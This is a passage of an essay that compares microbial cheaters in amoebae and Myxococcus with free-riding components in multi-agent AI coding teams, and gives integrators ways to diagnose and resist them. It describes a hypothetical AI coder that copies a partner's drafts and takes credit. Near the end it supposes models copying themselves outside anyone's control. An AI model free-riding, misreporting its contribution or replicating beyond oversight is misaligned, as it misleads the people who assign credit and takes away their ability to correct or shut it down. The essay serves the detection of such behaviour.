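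The non-fruiting cells produced 66% of the spores on average against the ancestor, but 34% against the cells that had evolved alongside them, which was not significantly different from 25%. Resistance had therefore evolved within 31 rounds, before the cheaters could take over.

Individual clones varied more. In 12 pairings of one non-fruiting clone with one fruiting clone from the same line, the cheater gained ground in four, made no clear gain or loss in two and lost ground in six. So some resisters appeared to be exploiting the cheaters. Levin and colleagues suggest that resistance may explain why none of the lines in the original experiment died out, although they can't rule out that some eventually would have.

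Jahan and colleagues describe a related result in *Myxococcus*. Cooperators spent 20 rounds with a cheater that the researchers replaced each round so that it couldn't evolve. By the end, the cooperators did better than the cheater in mixtures. They also helped normal bacteria that had not evolved resistance, but only when the cheater was present.

All this resistance arose through selection among cooperators, and a deployed Coder A doesn't evolve. It might notice that Coder B is copying and stop saving drafts where Coder B can read them, but there is little reason to count on that. In the fishing experiments by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, the cooperative agents could talk with the defector every round, and most groups still collapsed.

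Designers can build in resistance instead. Yang and colleagues describe systems that adjust an agent's influence based on its record. They also discuss Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that let a group reach agreement even if some members are faulty or malicious. The classical guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a team of five can have one such member but not two. These methods protect a group's decisions but don't ensure that every member does a fair share of the work.

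A cheater may also fail simply because its partners differ from the strain it came from. Schaal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, studied a *Myxococcus* mutant with a damaged signalling gene, csgA. The mutant cheated a laboratory strain almost identical to its parent. But it cheated none of the 23 wild strains it was mixed with, one at a time, and produced few or no spores in those mixtures.

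Schaal and colleagues repeated the test with a healthy relative of the mutant to see whether the wild strains' defense was specific to cheaters. The relative produced no detectable spores either. The wild strains suppressed outsiders in general, probably in part because many strains of this species release toxins.

Much smaller differences could also stop the cheater. Schaal and colleagues tested nine descendants of the laboratory strain that the cheater could exploit. These had evolved for 40 two-week cycles on rich food, where they never needed to form spores and never met a cheater, and each had gained at most 20 mutations. The cheater's estimated success was lower against eight of the nine than against their ancestor. Two of them, with only ten mutations each, were no longer vulnerable.

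The csgA mutant could exploit only close relatives of its parent, and not even all of those. This is a problem for the original cheater-cell argument that integrators should be wary of unrelated components. Schaal and colleagues call the set of strains that a cheater can exploit its "cheating range". An integrator could map Coder B's range by pairing it with several different coders. For instance, if Coder B's copying depends on Coder A saving readable drafts, a partner that saves only finished modules might give it much less to copy.

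Such differences can protect a team without selection for resistance, but they can also hinder honest work. The wild bacteria stopped a healthy newcomer as effectively as they stopped a cheater. Likewise, two coders that can't read each other's files can neither copy from each other nor build on each other's work. An integrator should therefore look for partners that Coder B can work with but not exploit, and only testing can identify them.

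### Don't mistake a low contribution for cheating

Biologists can't always tell which strain is cheating, even when they can count every spore. Jahan and colleagues report that cheating seems to be common between wild clones of both *D. discoideum* and *M. xanthus*, but add that there might sometimes be another explanation, such as that the apparent winner just behaves differently or that the two strains work badly together.

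Some strains turn the same proportion of their cells into spores whatever strain they are mixed with. If a strain that always turns 85% of its cells into spores is mixed with an equal number of cells from one that always turns 75%, it produces 53% of the spores. It looks like a cheater, but in an equal mixture with a strain that turns 90% of its cells into spores, it would look like a victim. *Shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* still counts a strain that produces more than its share this way as a "fixed cheater", although the strain behaves the same in the mixture as it does alone.

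Two strains can also produce few spores together without either exploiting the other, because their signals have changed in different ways since they separated. Jahan and colleagues compare this to the problems of hybrids between animal or plant populations that have evolved apart.

Schaal and colleagues found mutants that contributed very little without being cheaters. They disrupted the csgA gene at the same point in five strains. The laboratory strain still made about as many spores as before, but the four wild strains made at most 1% of their normal number. Each of these four mutants could make spores again when mixed with its own healthy parent, but it had no detectable advantage over the parent.

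When an AI component contributes little, a log of its actions may not show whether it was free-riding or failing. Yang and colleagues found that 20 of 44 evaluations recorded everything that happened during a run, but only one of those 20 reported an explicit map of which events depended on which. Even such a map doesn't prove what caused a failure, so Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with one thing changed.

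Integrators have an advantage over biologists here, since they can restore the same project and run it again. For the coding team, the useful change is to hide Coder A's files from Coder B:

| What Coder B does without Coder A's files | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Writes good code | It could have done the work and was probably free-riding |
| Tries and fails | It can't do the task |
| Writes good code only once it has the full specification | It lacked information |
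| Waits for Coder A | It may have misunderstood its role |

A model's output varies from run to run, so the integrator would need to repeat the test several times. It would also need to check that Coder B got credit for the copied work. The effort is worthwhile because a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair, such as replacing Coder B with another company's model that will fail in the same way if Coder B never received the specification. None of this depends on selection, and it applies equally to teams of copies.

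### Do engineers need the cells?

All five pieces of advice could have come from outside biology. Software engineers routinely test parts separately and then together, and they look for the cause of a failure before replacing anything. Security engineers keep clean backups and limit what each part of a system can do. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good collective result, and scoring models by marginal contribution applies this approach. Yang and colleagues recommend single-agent comparisons, proper recovery and replays without drawing on social amoebae. An integrator who relies on the biology may also wrongly conclude that copies of one model are the safest team.

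The objection is stronger against some of the advice than against the rest:

| Advice | Where engineers would find it anyway | What the biology adds | If ecosystem selection takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test components together | Integration testing | A measurement | More important, because the mixtures keep changing |
| Tie cooperation to a need | Mechanism design and access control | A hypothesis | Much more important |
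| Restart from a known copy | Backups | Only a picture | More important but harder to do |
| Expect partners to resist | Security engineering | A hypothesis | Much more important |
| Don't mistake a low contribution for cheating | Debugging | Only a picture | About as important as now |

An ordinary integration test shows whether the team's program works, while the mixing effect also shows which member gained from the others' presence and which lost. It only compares two results, so engineers could have invented it, but biologists have already used it to study exploitation and learned to vary the partners and proportions.

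Mechanism design usually takes the participants as given and changes the rules around them. The dimA gene suggests that a component's own make-up could stop it from free-riding while still doing its job well. This may be false for language models, but developers can test it, and someone focused only on rewards might not think of it.

The comparison with cheater cells adds nothing to the case for restarting. An engineer who had never heard of a single-cell bottleneck would still keep a backup, and one who took the bottleneck too literally might expect the backup to get rid of a faulty original. Any careful engineer would also give the warning about low contributions, although the disputes among biologists show that the mistake is easy to make.

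Security engineers already know that an attack on one kind of software may fail on another. Schaal and colleagues' results suggest that even a few incidental changes might be enough to stop a free rider from exploiting a partner. A developer could test this by making several lightly retrained versions of Coder A and counting how many Coder B can still exploit.

The biology would become more useful if models began to copy themselves in an open environment without anyone controlling it. Selection would then favour any variant that could free-ride without losing ability, so it would matter whether such variants are possible. Levin and colleagues' experiment would also become relevant as a forecast, because honest components that were hard to exploit could spread too, and free riders might not take over. But their resistance might not benefit people, just as some of the resistant amoebae took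 more than their own share. Restarting would also be much harder, because no one could be sure of reaching every copy.

There is little evidence from AI systems about such conditions. In 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, the same agents took part throughout. The other two let agents start new agents to a limited extent, but under a single administrator.
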